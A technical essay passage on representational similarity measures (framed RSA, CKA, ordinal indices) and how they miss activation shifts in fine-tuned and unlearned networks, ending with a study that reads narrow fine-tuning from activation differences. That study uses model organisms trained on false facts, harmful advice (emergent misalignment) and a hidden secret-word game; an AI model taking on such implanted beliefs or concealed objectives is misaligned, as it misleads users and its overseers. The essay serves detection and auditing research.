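No published study seems to have applied framed RSA to a fine-tuned, steered or unlearned network. Researchers mostly use measures that discard location. For example, *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) uses CKA to compare translation models with their common base model. The early layers remain almost perfectly aligned with the base, which the paper presents as confirmation that fine-tuning largely preserved the encoding of words. But CKA subtracts the centroids, so the activations in those layers could have shifted as a whole without lowering the score.

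What framed RSA would register in such cases can only be derived from the formulas. If a change adds the offset $v$ to every pattern, the distances to the reference patterns become

$$\lVert x+v\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + 2x^{\top}v + \lVert v\rVert^2$$

$$\lVert x+v-c\rVert^2 = \lVert x-c\rVert^2 + 2x^{\top}v + \lVert v\rVert^2 - 2ks$$

where $s$ is the sum of the entries of $v$. All other entries of the RDM stay the same.

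Distances to the origin make up a small share of the RDM in a realistic experiment. With $n$ inputs, the origin adds $n$ distances to the existing $n(n-1)/2$, so its share of the enlarged RDM is $2/(n+1)$, which is half for three inputs but only 2% for a hundred. Suppose that the distances to the origin are initially spread evenly among the others, and that a long offset moves them all to the top of the ranking. With a hundred inputs, the Spearman score falls only to about 0.96, and a longer offset has no further effect. The Pearson score depends heavily on the offset's length. If the distances to the origin initially have the same average and spread as the others, raising them all by one standard deviation gives a score of 0.99, and raising them by ten gives 0.58.

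A single score for the whole RDM is therefore a poor measure of location, and examining the distances to the origin separately is better. Subtraction is the right way to compare them, because a correlation ignores any increase that all inputs share. In the example, the squared distances to the origin rise by 8 for A, 4 for B and 8 for C.

Together with the other distances, they also show how far the centroid $m$ lies from the origin:

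$$\lVert m\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i<j}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$$

For A, B and C, this distance increases from 0.94 to 2.75. The increase of 1.81 is a little less than the offset's length of 2 because the centroid does not move directly away from the origin.

The increases also give some information about the offset's direction. For a pure offset, half the difference between the increases of two inputs $i$ and $j$ equals $v^{\top}(x_i-x_j)$. Suppose again that a concept is present in A and C but absent in B. The average increase is 8 with the concept and 4 without it, so half the difference is 2. Because this is positive, the offset points partly from the average pattern without the concept toward the average pattern with it.

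But the framed RDM leaves most of the offset's direction undetermined. It depends on $v$ only through its length, the sum of its entries and its dot products with the inputs' patterns. A hundred inputs and the uniform pattern span at most 101 of the 4,096 dimensions in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In the remaining 3,995 or more dimensions, the framed RDM depends only on the length of the offset's component. For example, if A, B and C have two additional units that are zero for every input, the offsets (0, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2) both raise the squared distances to the origin from 1, 1 and 2 to 5, 5 and 6. The two offsets produce identical framed RDMs, although they activate different units.

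Framed RSA cannot detect some movements of the patterns. For example, if the two additional units have the constant values 1 and −1, the offset (0, 0, −2, 2) swaps these values. Every pattern moves but keeps its length and its unit mean, so the framed RDM does not change. Reordering units never changes the framed RDM, because it leaves the origin and the uniform pattern as they were. Framed RSA therefore cannot detect the swap of two units that made the original probe's results misleading in the first section. More generally, it cannot detect any rotation or reflection that leaves $c$ in place. This is an advantage in the AlexNet test, which compares separately trained networks.

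For a network and its fine-tuned copy, directly subtracting the activations avoids these problems and gives the whole offset. Framed RSA would be more useful where the units don't correspond. *Lost but not erased* (2026) uses ordinary RSA to look for traces of a forgotten language in speech models. It compares "adoptee" models, which learned one language and then switched to another, with models that learned only one of the two. It counts it as a trace if an adoptee resembles the models of its first language more than a model that never heard that language does. Reference patterns would add location to this comparison, and to one between an unlearned network and a network trained from scratch without the unwanted material. In both cases, the researcher would first need to know how much the location varies between training runs that differ only in random seed.

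### A concept direction as a reference pattern

The reference patterns do not have to be the origin and $c$. If a researcher already has a concept direction, for example from a probe, a pattern $r$ along that direction could also serve as one. The derivation is the same as for the unit mean:

$$x^{\top}r = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x-z\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2 - \lVert x-r\rVert^2\big)$$

The framed RDM then contains the position of every input along the concept direction, which is what a linear probe uses before adding its threshold. If the probe reads the concept from the first unit, then $r$ = (1, 0) and the products are the activations of that unit. Both of the earlier changes now alter the framed RDM, because the offset (2, 0) moves all inputs equally along the concept direction and the swap of units changes which inputs lie further along it.

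Taylor and Kriegeskorte don't test this extension. For a network and its fine-tuned copy, it is a roundabout way to compute $x^{\top}r$, which the researcher could calculate directly from the activations. It might be more useful for networks whose units don't correspond. The researcher could estimate the concept direction separately in each network, for instance by subtracting the average pattern without the concept from the average pattern with it, and add a reference pattern of comparable length to each RDM. The result would depend on how well both directions capture the concept.

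### Normalisation layers and the uniform direction

Whether it is worth including $c$ depends on how much of an activation pattern lies along the uniform direction, and on what the network does with that part. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, give a geometric description of layer normalisation, a common version of the rescaling that transformers apply before each main step. It removes the component of the pattern along the uniform direction, scales the rest to length 1, and multiplies the result by $\sqrt{d}$:

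$$y = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x-\bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{\lVert x-\bar{x}\mathbf{1}\rVert}$$

The network then applies a learned scale and shift to each unit. These are the same for every pattern, so they cannot restore each pattern's own mean, which the first step removed. RMS normalisation, which the Llama models use, rescales without removing the mean.

For example, adding the uniform offset (2, 2) to A = (1, 0) gives (3, 2). Layer normalisation maps both patterns to (1, −1), while RMS normalisation maps the original to (1.41, 0) and the shifted one to (1.18, 0.78). So if a network applies layer normalisation before every block and before the output, adding the same number to all units of the residual stream does not change the output, though framed RSA would still detect the shift. With RMS normalisation, the same offset can affect every later computation.

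In practice, activation patterns in language models have only a small component along this direction to lose. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens from Wikipedia through seven models and measured the angle between each pattern and the uniform direction. In six of the models, including two with RMS normalisation, the average angle was between 88.7 and 90.0 degrees. At such angles, the uniform component accounts for about a thousandth of the pattern's squared length or less. In the seventh, GPT-2 XL, the average was 101.5 degrees, at which the uniform component accounts for about 4%.

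When a pattern $x$ is at right angles to $c$, $x^{\top}c = 0$, so its squared distance to $c$ equals its squared distance to the origin plus a constant. In most of these models, then, the distances to $c$ would largely repeat the distances to the origin. AlexNet, by contrast, replaces negative activations with zero, so patterns recorded after that step have a substantial positive mean. The improvement from adding $c$ in AlexNet and in the brain data may well not carry over to the residual stream of a language model.

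When the angles are close to 90 degrees, the unit means are close to zero, so subtracting them barely changes the patterns, and correlation distance is almost the same as cosine distance. The language-model comparisons that use correlation distance therefore probably lose little information by discarding the unit means. The GPT-2 XL result shows that this needs to be checked for each model.

### The case for removing unit means

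Brain researchers have a specific reason to subtract the unit mean. An fMRI scanner measures small volumes called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?* (Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte, 2025) models a voxel's signal as a weighted average of the activity of its neurons, with random, non-negative weights. Averaging preserves activity that all neurons share but largely cancels out differences between neurons, so the distances between voxel patterns exaggerate differences in overall activity.

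Their calculations and simulations show that subtracting each pattern's mean over voxels corrects this distortion. Correlation distance includes this subtraction, which helps explain why it has worked so well in brain imaging. They recommend subtracting the mean and then using a squared Euclidean or similar distance. Correlation distance also scales all patterns to the same variance, so two weak responses that are mostly noise can appear very different.

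The journal eLife published the unrevised preprint with its reviews. The model assumes that the weights of different voxels are independent, which two reviewers considered unlikely, partly because fMRI has limited spatial resolution. One of them also pointed out that a stimulus may increase activity across a whole population of neurons, for example because it is arousing, in which case subtracting the mean would remove a real effect.

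This paper and *Framed RSA* share an author, and their recommendations conflict less than they may seem to. This paper addresses a distortion that arises when a measurement pools many neurons, while *Framed RSA* addresses the information lost when a comparison uses only distances among the inputs. The pooling argument does not apply to artificial networks, because the researcher can record every unit. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte also find that recording a random sample of single neurons leaves the distances undistorted. Removing the unit means of a network's layer is therefore a decision about what to compare, and the best argument for it is that a network with layer normalisation removes them too.

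### A model ranking that depends on the centroid

Correlation distance removes each pattern's own mean but not the centroid of the whole set. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, shows that leaving the centroid in can reverse a result. Several studies, including earlier work by Leutenegger, had reported that image networks with random weights match the primary visual cortex (V1) at least as well as trained networks do. In the new study, Leutenegger compares both kinds of network with fMRI data under different voxel normalisations.

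In the Natural Scenes Dataset, using raw responses and correlation distance, the untrained network's RSA score was 0.116 higher than the trained network's on average, and higher in all eight people. The dataset's standard procedure subtracts each voxel's mean within a recording session and divides by its standard deviation. After this step, the untrained network's score was 0.012 lower on average and was not higher in any of them.

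The raw responses to all images share a profile, which amounts to a large centroid. Images that evoke a strong response along this profile produce highly correlated patterns, whatever the images show, so the RDM mainly reflects how strongly the region responds to each image. Leutenegger found a correlation of 0.88 between the brain RDM and a matrix built only from these response strengths, compared with 0.07 after normalisation. The corresponding correlation was 0.56 for the untrained network and 0.21 for the trained one. Removing this structure from the RDMs of both brain and network turned the untrained network's lead of 0.116 into a deficit of 0.009. The two networks matched the brain about equally well on which images evoke strong responses, but the untrained network had scored higher because response strength dominated its RDM more, as it did in the brain data.

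The choice of normalisation made almost no difference with Euclidean distances, because a common profile cancels when one pattern is subtracted from another. A regression that predicted each voxel's response from the network's units consistently favoured the trained network, because the regression's constant term absorbs the profile.

The same mechanism could affect a comparison of a network before and after steering. A score based on correlation distance does not separate a change in location from a change in arrangement, but Euclidean distances with reference patterns do.

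Before downloading this dataset's raw data, Leutenegger had committed to the prediction that raw responses would create the advantage, which makes the reversal more convincing. The explanation is less complete for a second dataset, THINGS, which covers three people. There, the untrained network remains 0.023 ahead with Euclidean distances under every normalisation, so a common profile cannot be the cause. Across the study, 24 of 88 predictions failed.

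## Shifting only some of the inputs: an experiment on centred kernel alignment

Adding the same vector to every activation pattern leaves the centred kernel alignment (CKA) between the original and shifted patterns at exactly 1, but adding it to only some patterns can bring CKA close to 0. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) call shifting only some patterns a *subset translation*. They derived how far it lowers CKA and showed that CKA can fall while a linear classifier still separates the classes equally well.

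Partial shifts matter for unlearning, where evaluations usually use two kinds of input. *Forget inputs* concern the material that the network should lose, and *retain inputs* are those on which it should not change. Some unlearning methods are designed to shift only the activations of the forget inputs. Whether CKA or RSA detects this shift depends on which inputs the researcher compares.

### How far CKA can fall

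Suppose that the original patterns $x_i$ are centred. A share $\rho$ of the inputs, the set $S$, stays in place, and all the others move a distance $c$ in the direction of a unit vector $v$. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original and the shifted patterns approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\cdot\;\frac{\lVert m_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{PR}}}$$

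Here $m_S$ is the centroid of the inputs that stay. The *participation ratio* $d_{\mathrm{PR}}$ estimates how many dimensions the patterns occupy. It is 1 if the patterns all lie along one line and equals the number of units if they spread equally in all directions. The limit does not depend on $v$, the direction in which the inputs move.

The proof contains an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. If $m_R$ is the original centroid of the inputs that move, the first two factors together equal

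$$b = \frac{\rho(1-\rho)\,\lVert m_S-m_R\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2}$$

This is the share of the patterns' original variance that lies between the two groups. The limit is $b\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{PR}}}$, so CKA stays high only if the original network already separated the inputs that move from those that don't. The formula is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which group moves.

Davari and colleagues emphasise the factor $\rho/(1-\rho)$, which is about 1/10,000 if one input out of 10,000 changes its position relative to the rest. They expect the other factors to be small too, because training usually keeps weights and activations small. That argument is not convincing, because the formula divides one squared length by another, so shrinking all the activations leaves the result unchanged. The limit also depends on which inputs move, not only on their share. If the moved inputs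 are chosen at random, $b$ averages $1/(n-1)$ however many there are. With a thousand inputs and a participation ratio of 20, the limit is then about 0.004. But if the inputs form ten tight clusters of equal size, all equally far apart, and one cluster moves, the limit is ⅓.

CKA is even less sensitive to a shift for the three patterns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). Shifting only A by (2, 0) gives a CKA of 0.92, and shifting it infinitely far gives 0.79, because A's separation from B and C already accounts for 62.5% of the variance.

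### Blocks of shifted and unshifted inputs

CKA compares two tables of inner products between inputs, and a large subset translation fills one of these tables with a block pattern. Moving part of the inputs also moves the centroid, by $(1-\rho)cv$. After centring, the inputs that stayed are therefore displaced by $-(1-\rho)cv$ and those that moved by $\rho cv$. This adds the following terms to the inner products:

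| | Stayed | Moved |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed | $(1-\rho)^2c^2$ | $-\rho(1-\rho)c^2$ |
| Moved | $-\rho(1-\rho)c^2$ | $\rho^2c^2$ |

All other terms grow at most in proportion to $c$, so for a long shift the table depends almost entirely on which inputs moved, and hardly at all on how similar the inputs otherwise are.

A Euclidean RDM develops similar blocks. The distance between two inputs stays the same if both moved or both stayed. If $x$ moved and $y$ stayed, the squared distance becomes

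$$\lVert x+cv-y\rVert^2 = \lVert x-y\rVert^2 + 2c\,v^{\top}(x-y) + c^2$$

In the example, the shift of (2, 0) moves A to (3, 0):

| Pair | Squared distance before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 10 |
| A and C | 1 | 5 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |

RSA gives 0.90 with a Pearson comparator and 0.87 with a Spearman one. As the shift grows, the Pearson score approaches 0.5, which is the correlation between the original distances and a table with a 1 for each pair that the shift separates and a 0 for the remaining pair.

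The unmoved inputs thus have the same role as the reference patterns in framed RSA, and there are usually many more of them. If 50 of 100 inputs move, 2,500 distances connect a moved input with an unmoved one, whereas the origin would add 100 distances.

### Tests on points, images and retrained networks

Davari and colleagues first tested artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes with sides of length 1 and centres 1.1 apart, then moved the second cube in a random direction. CKA soon dropped below 0.2, although the distances within each cube were unchanged and the cubes remained separate. According to the formula, CKA approaches about 0.11 as the shift grows. A shift of 10, which is less than the average distance of about 13 between two points in the same cube, already lowers linear CKA to about 0.2. Nonlinear CKA also dropped, except in a version that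 takes only very close neighbours into account.

The second test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers recorded the activations of an image network's last hidden layer for 10,000 training images and fitted linear boundaries that separated the classes with about 91% accuracy. They then shifted the activations of one class at a time in a direction that crossed none of these boundaries. CKA quickly fell to about 0, while a linear classifier still classified more than 90% of both the original and the shifted activations correctly. Shifting the activations of a single image also reduced CKA sharply, but only at much greater distances.

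We can run a small version of this test on the three patterns. If a probe reads a concept from the first unit, shifting A by (0, −2) doesn't change the probe's output. But the squared distances change from 2, 1 and 1 to 10, 9 and 1, and CKA falls to 0.85. Such a shift also has no effect on the next layer of a network if that layer's weights are at right angles to $v$.

In both tests, the researchers shifted stored activations without running the network on them. In a third experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 network further to raise or lower the CKA between its own layers, with a penalty for changing its outputs. The network's accuracy was 85.9% before this training, 85.5% after they maximised CKA between all layers and 85.4% after they minimised it. Accuracy on distorted images also barely changed. In the network with maximised CKA, the activations for a group of images from a single class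 had moved far from all the others. The optimisation had therefore produced a subset translation, although the training objective did not specify one.

This shows that CKA can be changed almost at will, but it doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning causes such changes. Davari and colleagues write that many applications may never encounter the shifts they studied, and they recommend using several measures together. Scores can also be misleadingly low without partial shifts. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA between two networks that compute the same function can approach zero merely because one contains duplicated units.

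### Choosing the inputs for a before-and-after test

Suppose unlearning moves every forget input by the same vector and leaves the retain inputs where they were. On the forget inputs alone, the change is a pure offset, so CKA and Euclidean RSA both equal 1. They also equal 1 on the retain inputs alone. These measures can detect the shift only in a set that contains both kinds of input.

For example, let A and C be forget inputs and B a retain input. Adding an offset of (2, 0) to A and C leaves the distance between them at 1, but the squared distance from B rises from 2 to 10 for A and from 1 to 9 for C. RSA with a Pearson comparator gives 0.59 on all three inputs.

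Published evaluations often do not compute CKA on forget and retain inputs together. *Erase at the Core* (2026) computes CKA between the original and the unlearned network on forget inputs alone and treats a lower value as better. A method that shifted the representations of all forget inputs by the same vector, however large, would receive the same score as a network that had unlearned nothing. *POUR* (2025) defines separate CKA scores for forget and retain inputs, each against both the original network and one retrained without the unwanted data. None of these four scores depends on the distances between forget and retain inputs. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) uses entirely different datasets, which is a sensible way to test whether generally useful features survive but cannot show where the forget inputs lie in the network's representation space.

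Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, also compute CKA separately but add a measure of location. They removed one class from image networks with several unlearning methods and compared the results with ten networks trained from scratch without that class. For each set of inputs, they calculated how the centroid had moved from its position in the original network, then took the cosine between the movements caused by unlearning and by retraining. With an unlearning method called SSD, CKA on the retain inputs was 0.897, close to the 0.926 of a further retrained network, so judging by CKA alone, the retain inputs would seem to be almost where retraining would have put them. But the cosine was −0.336, compared with 0.543 for the retrained network.

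These cosines call for some caution because the retrained networks used different random seeds, so their units may not correspond to those of the original. Even if the three centroids were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between the two movements would be 0.5, because both start from the same original centroid. The value of 0.543 is therefore not evidence that retraining moves the retain inputs in a consistent direction.

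The number of inputs matters as well. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that standard CKA is too high when there are few inputs and many units. They cite an approximation for unrelated random data which, for two layers with $p$ units each and $n$ inputs, simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p+n+1}$$

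With 4,096 units, two unrelated sets of random patterns would have a standard CKA score of 0.98 for 100 inputs and 0.80 for 1,000. Real activations usually occupy fewer dimensions, so the effect is smaller, but a forget set of a few dozen prompts is still too small for standard CKA. Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version, which is about 0 for unrelated data, and a control in which the researcher shuffles the inputs of one network.

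Adding retain inputs makes a partial shift visible, but the score then depends on the ratio of forget to retain inputs. It is more informative to split the RDM into blocks and separately compare the distances among forget inputs, among retain inputs, and between the two. If the forget inputs all shift by the same vector, only the distances between forget and retain inputs change.

### Outliers that were there before the change

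Language models contain displaced patterns even without unlearning. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes *massive activations*, extreme values that a small number of tokens have in a few units. These tokens have nearly the same activation pattern whatever the text.

An outlier that stays in the same place can hide the movement of the other inputs. For example, if A and C swap positions, CKA between the old and new patterns is 0.70. If the comparison also includes a fourth input at (100, 0) that does not move, CKA rounds to 1.000, because both tables of inner products then mainly reflect the distance between this input and the other three. A similar effect occurs between the layers of a single network. Davari and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a few dominant inputs caused the high CKA between the late layers of very large image networks.

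Averaging over tokens doesn't solve this problem. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) initially averaged the activations of all tokens and found a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, even random ones. A single token near the start of the text dominated every average, so the study excluded the first position. A comparison before and after fine-tuning should also exclude it, or at least report the result with and without such tokens.

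### Offsets that differ between recording sessions

The researcher wants to find the shift in the unlearning example, but in brain research a shift is often a nuisance. Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, simulated a brain that represents stimuli exactly as a model does, except that each of ten recording sessions adds the same vector multiplied by a different random number between −5 and 5. These shifts reduced the RSA score from 1.00 to 0.29.

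The offset cancels when one stimulus is subtracted from another in the same session, but if the sessions are equally long, about nine in ten pairs come from different sessions. Kamitani proposes a measure that instead tests whether the difference between two stimuli in one system translates into the corresponding difference in the other. This measure is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for chance, and the session offsets raised it only from 0.039 to 0.056.

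In a language model, prompt formats, for instance, could play the role of recording sessions if fine-tuning added a different offset for each format. The RSA score over all prompts would then drop even if the arrangement within every format were intact. Comparing the prompts of each format separately would distinguish such offsets from a real rearrangement.

### Measures that resist outliers

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) treats CKA's sensitivity to a few displaced points as a defect and proposes two measures that use only the order of distances. For every set of three inputs, the *triplet similarity index* (TSI) checks whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. The score is the proportion of these comparisons with the same result in both networks. The *quadruplet similarity index* (QSI)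 instead compares the distance between two inputs with the distance between two others. Both indices are about 0.5 for unrelated representations, regardless of the number of inputs or units.

This design limits how much a small group of inputs can affect TSI. If a share $q$ of the inputs changes in any way, the comparisons that involve only unchanged inputs still agree, so TSI between the old and new patterns is at least about $(1-q)^3$. Soares and colleagues moved 2% of 1,000 random points by increasing distances. CKA eventually fell to nearly zero, while TSI stayed in line with its guaranteed minimum of about 0.94. They found similar results with 10,000 activation patterns from an image transformer.

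The same guarantee is a drawback if those 2% are the forget inputs. TSI is then certain to be at least 0.94 before the researcher looks at the network, so a high score is no evidence that the forget inputs are still in place. CKA near zero is also misleading here, because it suggests a complete rearrangement when 98% of the inputs have not moved.

With larger groups, TSI can detect a shift, but it is not sensitive to distance. Shifting A by $(c, 0)$ gives the same TSI of ⅔ for every positive $c$, because the only comparison that changes is the original tie between C's distances to A and B. RSA with a Spearman comparator is also constant, at 0.87. Now suppose that half of the inputs involve a concept and that each input is already closer to all inputs of its own kind than to any of the other kind. Moving the two groups further apart can then change only the comparisons between one input and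 two of the other kind. These are a quarter of the total, so TSI cannot fall below about 0.75, however far the groups move.

An ordinal measure is more useful for detecting a change in which groups are neighbours. Soares and colleagues give an example with three tight clusters, in which the third moves from near the first to near the second. Measures based on each point's nearest neighbours still give a perfect score, because those neighbours are in the same cluster and move with it, but TSI and QSI both fall below 1. For unlearning, an ordinal measure could therefore reveal that forget inputs now lie near a different subject.

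Whether a similarity score should be robust therefore depends on why some points have moved. In brain data, those points may be faulty measurements, and a score that ignores them is then more accurate. A network's activations contain no such measurement noise, so if a point differs before and after a modification, the modification moved it. A robust score is still appropriate for checking that the retain inputs have kept their arrangement, apart from a few stray tokens. For the forget inputs, direct subtraction is better because it shows how far each one has moved.

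## Mean activation differences after narrow fine-tuning

The average difference between a fine-tuned language model's activations and the original's can reveal what the fine-tuning was about, even when both models are processing unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed this with 33 models, some of which had learned false facts about baking cakes or voting in Kansas. The average difference is the shift in the centroid of the activations, which CKA and Euclidean RSA discard. Subtraction recovers this shift without reference patterns because the two models share their coordinates.

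Models like these are called *model organisms*. Researchers train a known peculiarity into a model, then use the model to study the peculiarity or to test methods for detecting it. Because they know what they put in, they can check whether a method finds it.

### Turning the difference into words

Minder and colleagues call their method the *Activation Difference Lens*. It has four steps.

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 texts from a general pretraining corpus. Record the activations after the middle layer at each of the first five token positions.
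2. Subtract the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the texts separately for each position.
3. Convert each of the five average differences into a list of tokens.
4. Use each average difference as a steering vector while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary chat prompts.

With $h_{i,j}$ for the activation pattern of text $i$ at position $j$, the average over $N$ texts is

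$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\mathrm{ft}}_{i,j}-h^{\mathrm{base}}_{i,j}\big)$$

Averaging each token position separately keeps one unusual position from dominating the result. This matters because some tokens at the start of a text have extreme activations. In Gemma 3 1B, the first position always holds the same start-of-text marker, so the activation difference there is identical for all 10,000 texts. At other positions the difference can vary between texts, so a clear average does not show that every text has shifted by the same vector.

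The researchers convert a difference to tokens in two ways. The *logit lens* treats it as the last layer's output and applies the model's final normalisation and the matrix that turns activations into token scores. *Patchscope* uses the model's later layers. The researchers give the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats a few words, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. At the question mark, they replace the middle-layer activation with a multiple of the average difference and record which next tokens the model assigns high probability. If the difference represents a word, the model tends to produce that word.

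Patchscope's results depend on the words in the prompt and on the multiple of the vector. Minder and colleagues therefore use three prompts and keep only tokens that rank highly in all of them. They also try 30 multiples and have another language model pick the one that gives the most coherent set of tokens. This selection could make even a meaningless vector look meaningful, so they use each model's average activations, without subtraction, as a baseline.

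The steering experiments add the same multiple of the mean activation difference at every token position. This multiple is the largest at which at least eight of ten sample answers pass a language model's coherence check.

Patchscope and steering both first rescale the difference to the typical length of an activation pattern, so they use only its direction. A small displacement can therefore be as readable as a large one. To find how far the centroid has moved, researchers need to measure the length of $\bar\delta_j$ separately.

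### The 33 fine-tuned models

Minder and colleagues themselves trained the 20 models with false facts and took the others from earlier studies. Each model belongs to one of four families.

| Family | Fine-tuning data | Models |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | Synthetic documents that present a false claim as true | 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports | 6 |
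| Subliminal learning | Sequences of numbers that give the model a preference for cats | 1 |
| Taboo | A game in which the model gives hints about a secret word | 6 |

The first family combines five false claims with four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. For instance, one set of documents recommends baking cakes at 450°F with frozen butter. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on harmful answers in one narrow area also starts giving harmful answers in others.

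At the most informative position, a grader model that had been given the subject of the fine-tuning judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens to be related to it. The baselines produced far fewer related tokens. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For the model trained on number sequences, they included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When the researchers steered this model and prompted it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

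The token grader is not very precise. Three grader models agreed only moderately on which tokens were relevant, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the one used in the main results marked the most tokens as relevant. But all three found many more relevant tokens in the activation differences than in the baselines.

The researchers also measured the difference at later token positions, up to the 128th, where it still carried some information, though generally less. Deeper layers gave more relevant tokens, but steering worked best from the middle layer. Training all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter made the trace slightly stronger.

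The lens does not require the exact model that was fine-tuned. Before the models were fine-tuned on false facts, they had gone through chat training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. For two of them, Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of the version from before chat training, so the difference included the effects of both chat training and the false facts. The trace of the false facts was weaker, but they could still be identified about as well as when the chat-trained version was subtracted.

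### Grading the guesses of an agent

People can read what they expect into a list of tokens, so Minder and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5 interpret the lists and describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent received the tokens for all five positions, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. It could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. For comparison, other agents saw only unsteered answers to the same 20 prompts and could chat with both models.

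A second language model, which knew the true purpose, graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 meant that the description contained no correct information. The requirements for a 2, which the researchers count as identifying the broad objective, were fairly low:

- For false facts, the agent had to name the rough topic. For documents about the productivity of Mercedes, "business strategy" would be enough.
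- For emergent misalignment, it had to name a field such as medicine, or notice that the model gives advice in a peculiar way.
- For the cat-loving model, it had to mention animals.
- For the taboo game, it had to make a guess related to the secret word.

Higher grades required details. For false facts, a grade of 4 meant identifying about a quarter of the key claims in general terms or at least a tenth of them exactly. The table shows the percentage of models for which each agent reached a given grade, based on five runs per model.

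| Agent | Prompts to the models | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences were thus far more useful than 50 prompts. The chat-only agents did well mainly on the taboo models, whose responses openly show that they have learned a guessing game. The abstract's claim that the lens is over 30 times better at identifying specific details comes from comparing 30% with 1%. Since 1% of 33 models is less than one model, that ratio is very unstable, and the absolute difference is more informative.

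The result does not seem to depend on the agent or grader. Minder and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and had three models grade the descriptions. In a regression on all the grades, access to the activation differences had the largest positive effect, and neither the agent nor the grader made a clear difference. The graders agreed much better on the descriptions (alpha of 0.81) than on individual tokens.

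### Other ways to read the same difference

Later work has used the lens as a baseline. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) trains a crosscoder, which describes the activations of both models with a shared dictionary of sparse features, and looks for features that distinguish the fine-tuned model. It reports scores comparable to the lens's on emergent misalignment and false facts, without using an agent that questions the models. For the lens, it used the best published score on each task rather than rerunning the method under the same conditions. The paper attributes the lens's advantage in some settings to the agent's follow-up questions. Those questions can explain only part of the lens's success, because Minder and colleagues' agent reached a grade of 2 for 82% of the models without asking any.

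*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) criticizes the logit lens for assuming that a direction in a middle layer already has the same meaning as in the output layer. The earlier experiments with trained steering vectors give reason to doubt this, since the shift caused by an early vector soon pointed in a very different direction from a vector trained at a later layer. The paper instead proposes multiplying the difference by a Jacobian, a matrix that estimates how a small change in one layer affects the model's final activations, and then converting the result to tokens. Patchscope also accounts for the later layers, by passing the difference through them, which may be why Minder and colleagues found it more informative than the logit lens.

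*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the list of tokens with a description in sentences. It uses only neutral prompts, which do not mention a taboo model's secret word or provoke the trained behaviour. This control is important for any such method, because if a prompt mentions the subject, the reader can guess it from the prompt alone.

### Replacing the component along the offset

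A readable offset could still be a by-product that the model does not use. Minder and colleagues suspected that the offset helps the model predict the fine-tuning data. If every training document is about the same subject, a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject regardless of the input text. This should make its predictions worse on other texts, so the offset would be a form of overfitting.

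To test this, they ran both models in parallel on the same text. At every token, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned activation along $\bar\delta$ with the component from the original model:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\mathrm{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\mathrm{ft}}, \qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

The matrix $P$ projects a pattern onto the line through the origin in the direction of $\bar\delta$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. For example, suppose fine-tuning moved A from (1, 0) to (3, 1) and the average difference is (2, 0). The replacement produces (1, 1), which restores the first unit's original value and keeps the second unit's new one.

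An equivalent form shows what the test removes:

$$\tilde h = h^{\mathrm{ft}} - P\big(h^{\mathrm{ft}}-h^{\mathrm{base}}\big)$$

This undoes every change fine-tuning made along the direction of $\bar\delta$, including changes specific to one token. Subtracting $\bar\delta$ itself would remove only the constant part. The test therefore shows that the direction matters, but it doesn't show that a constant shift along it is enough.

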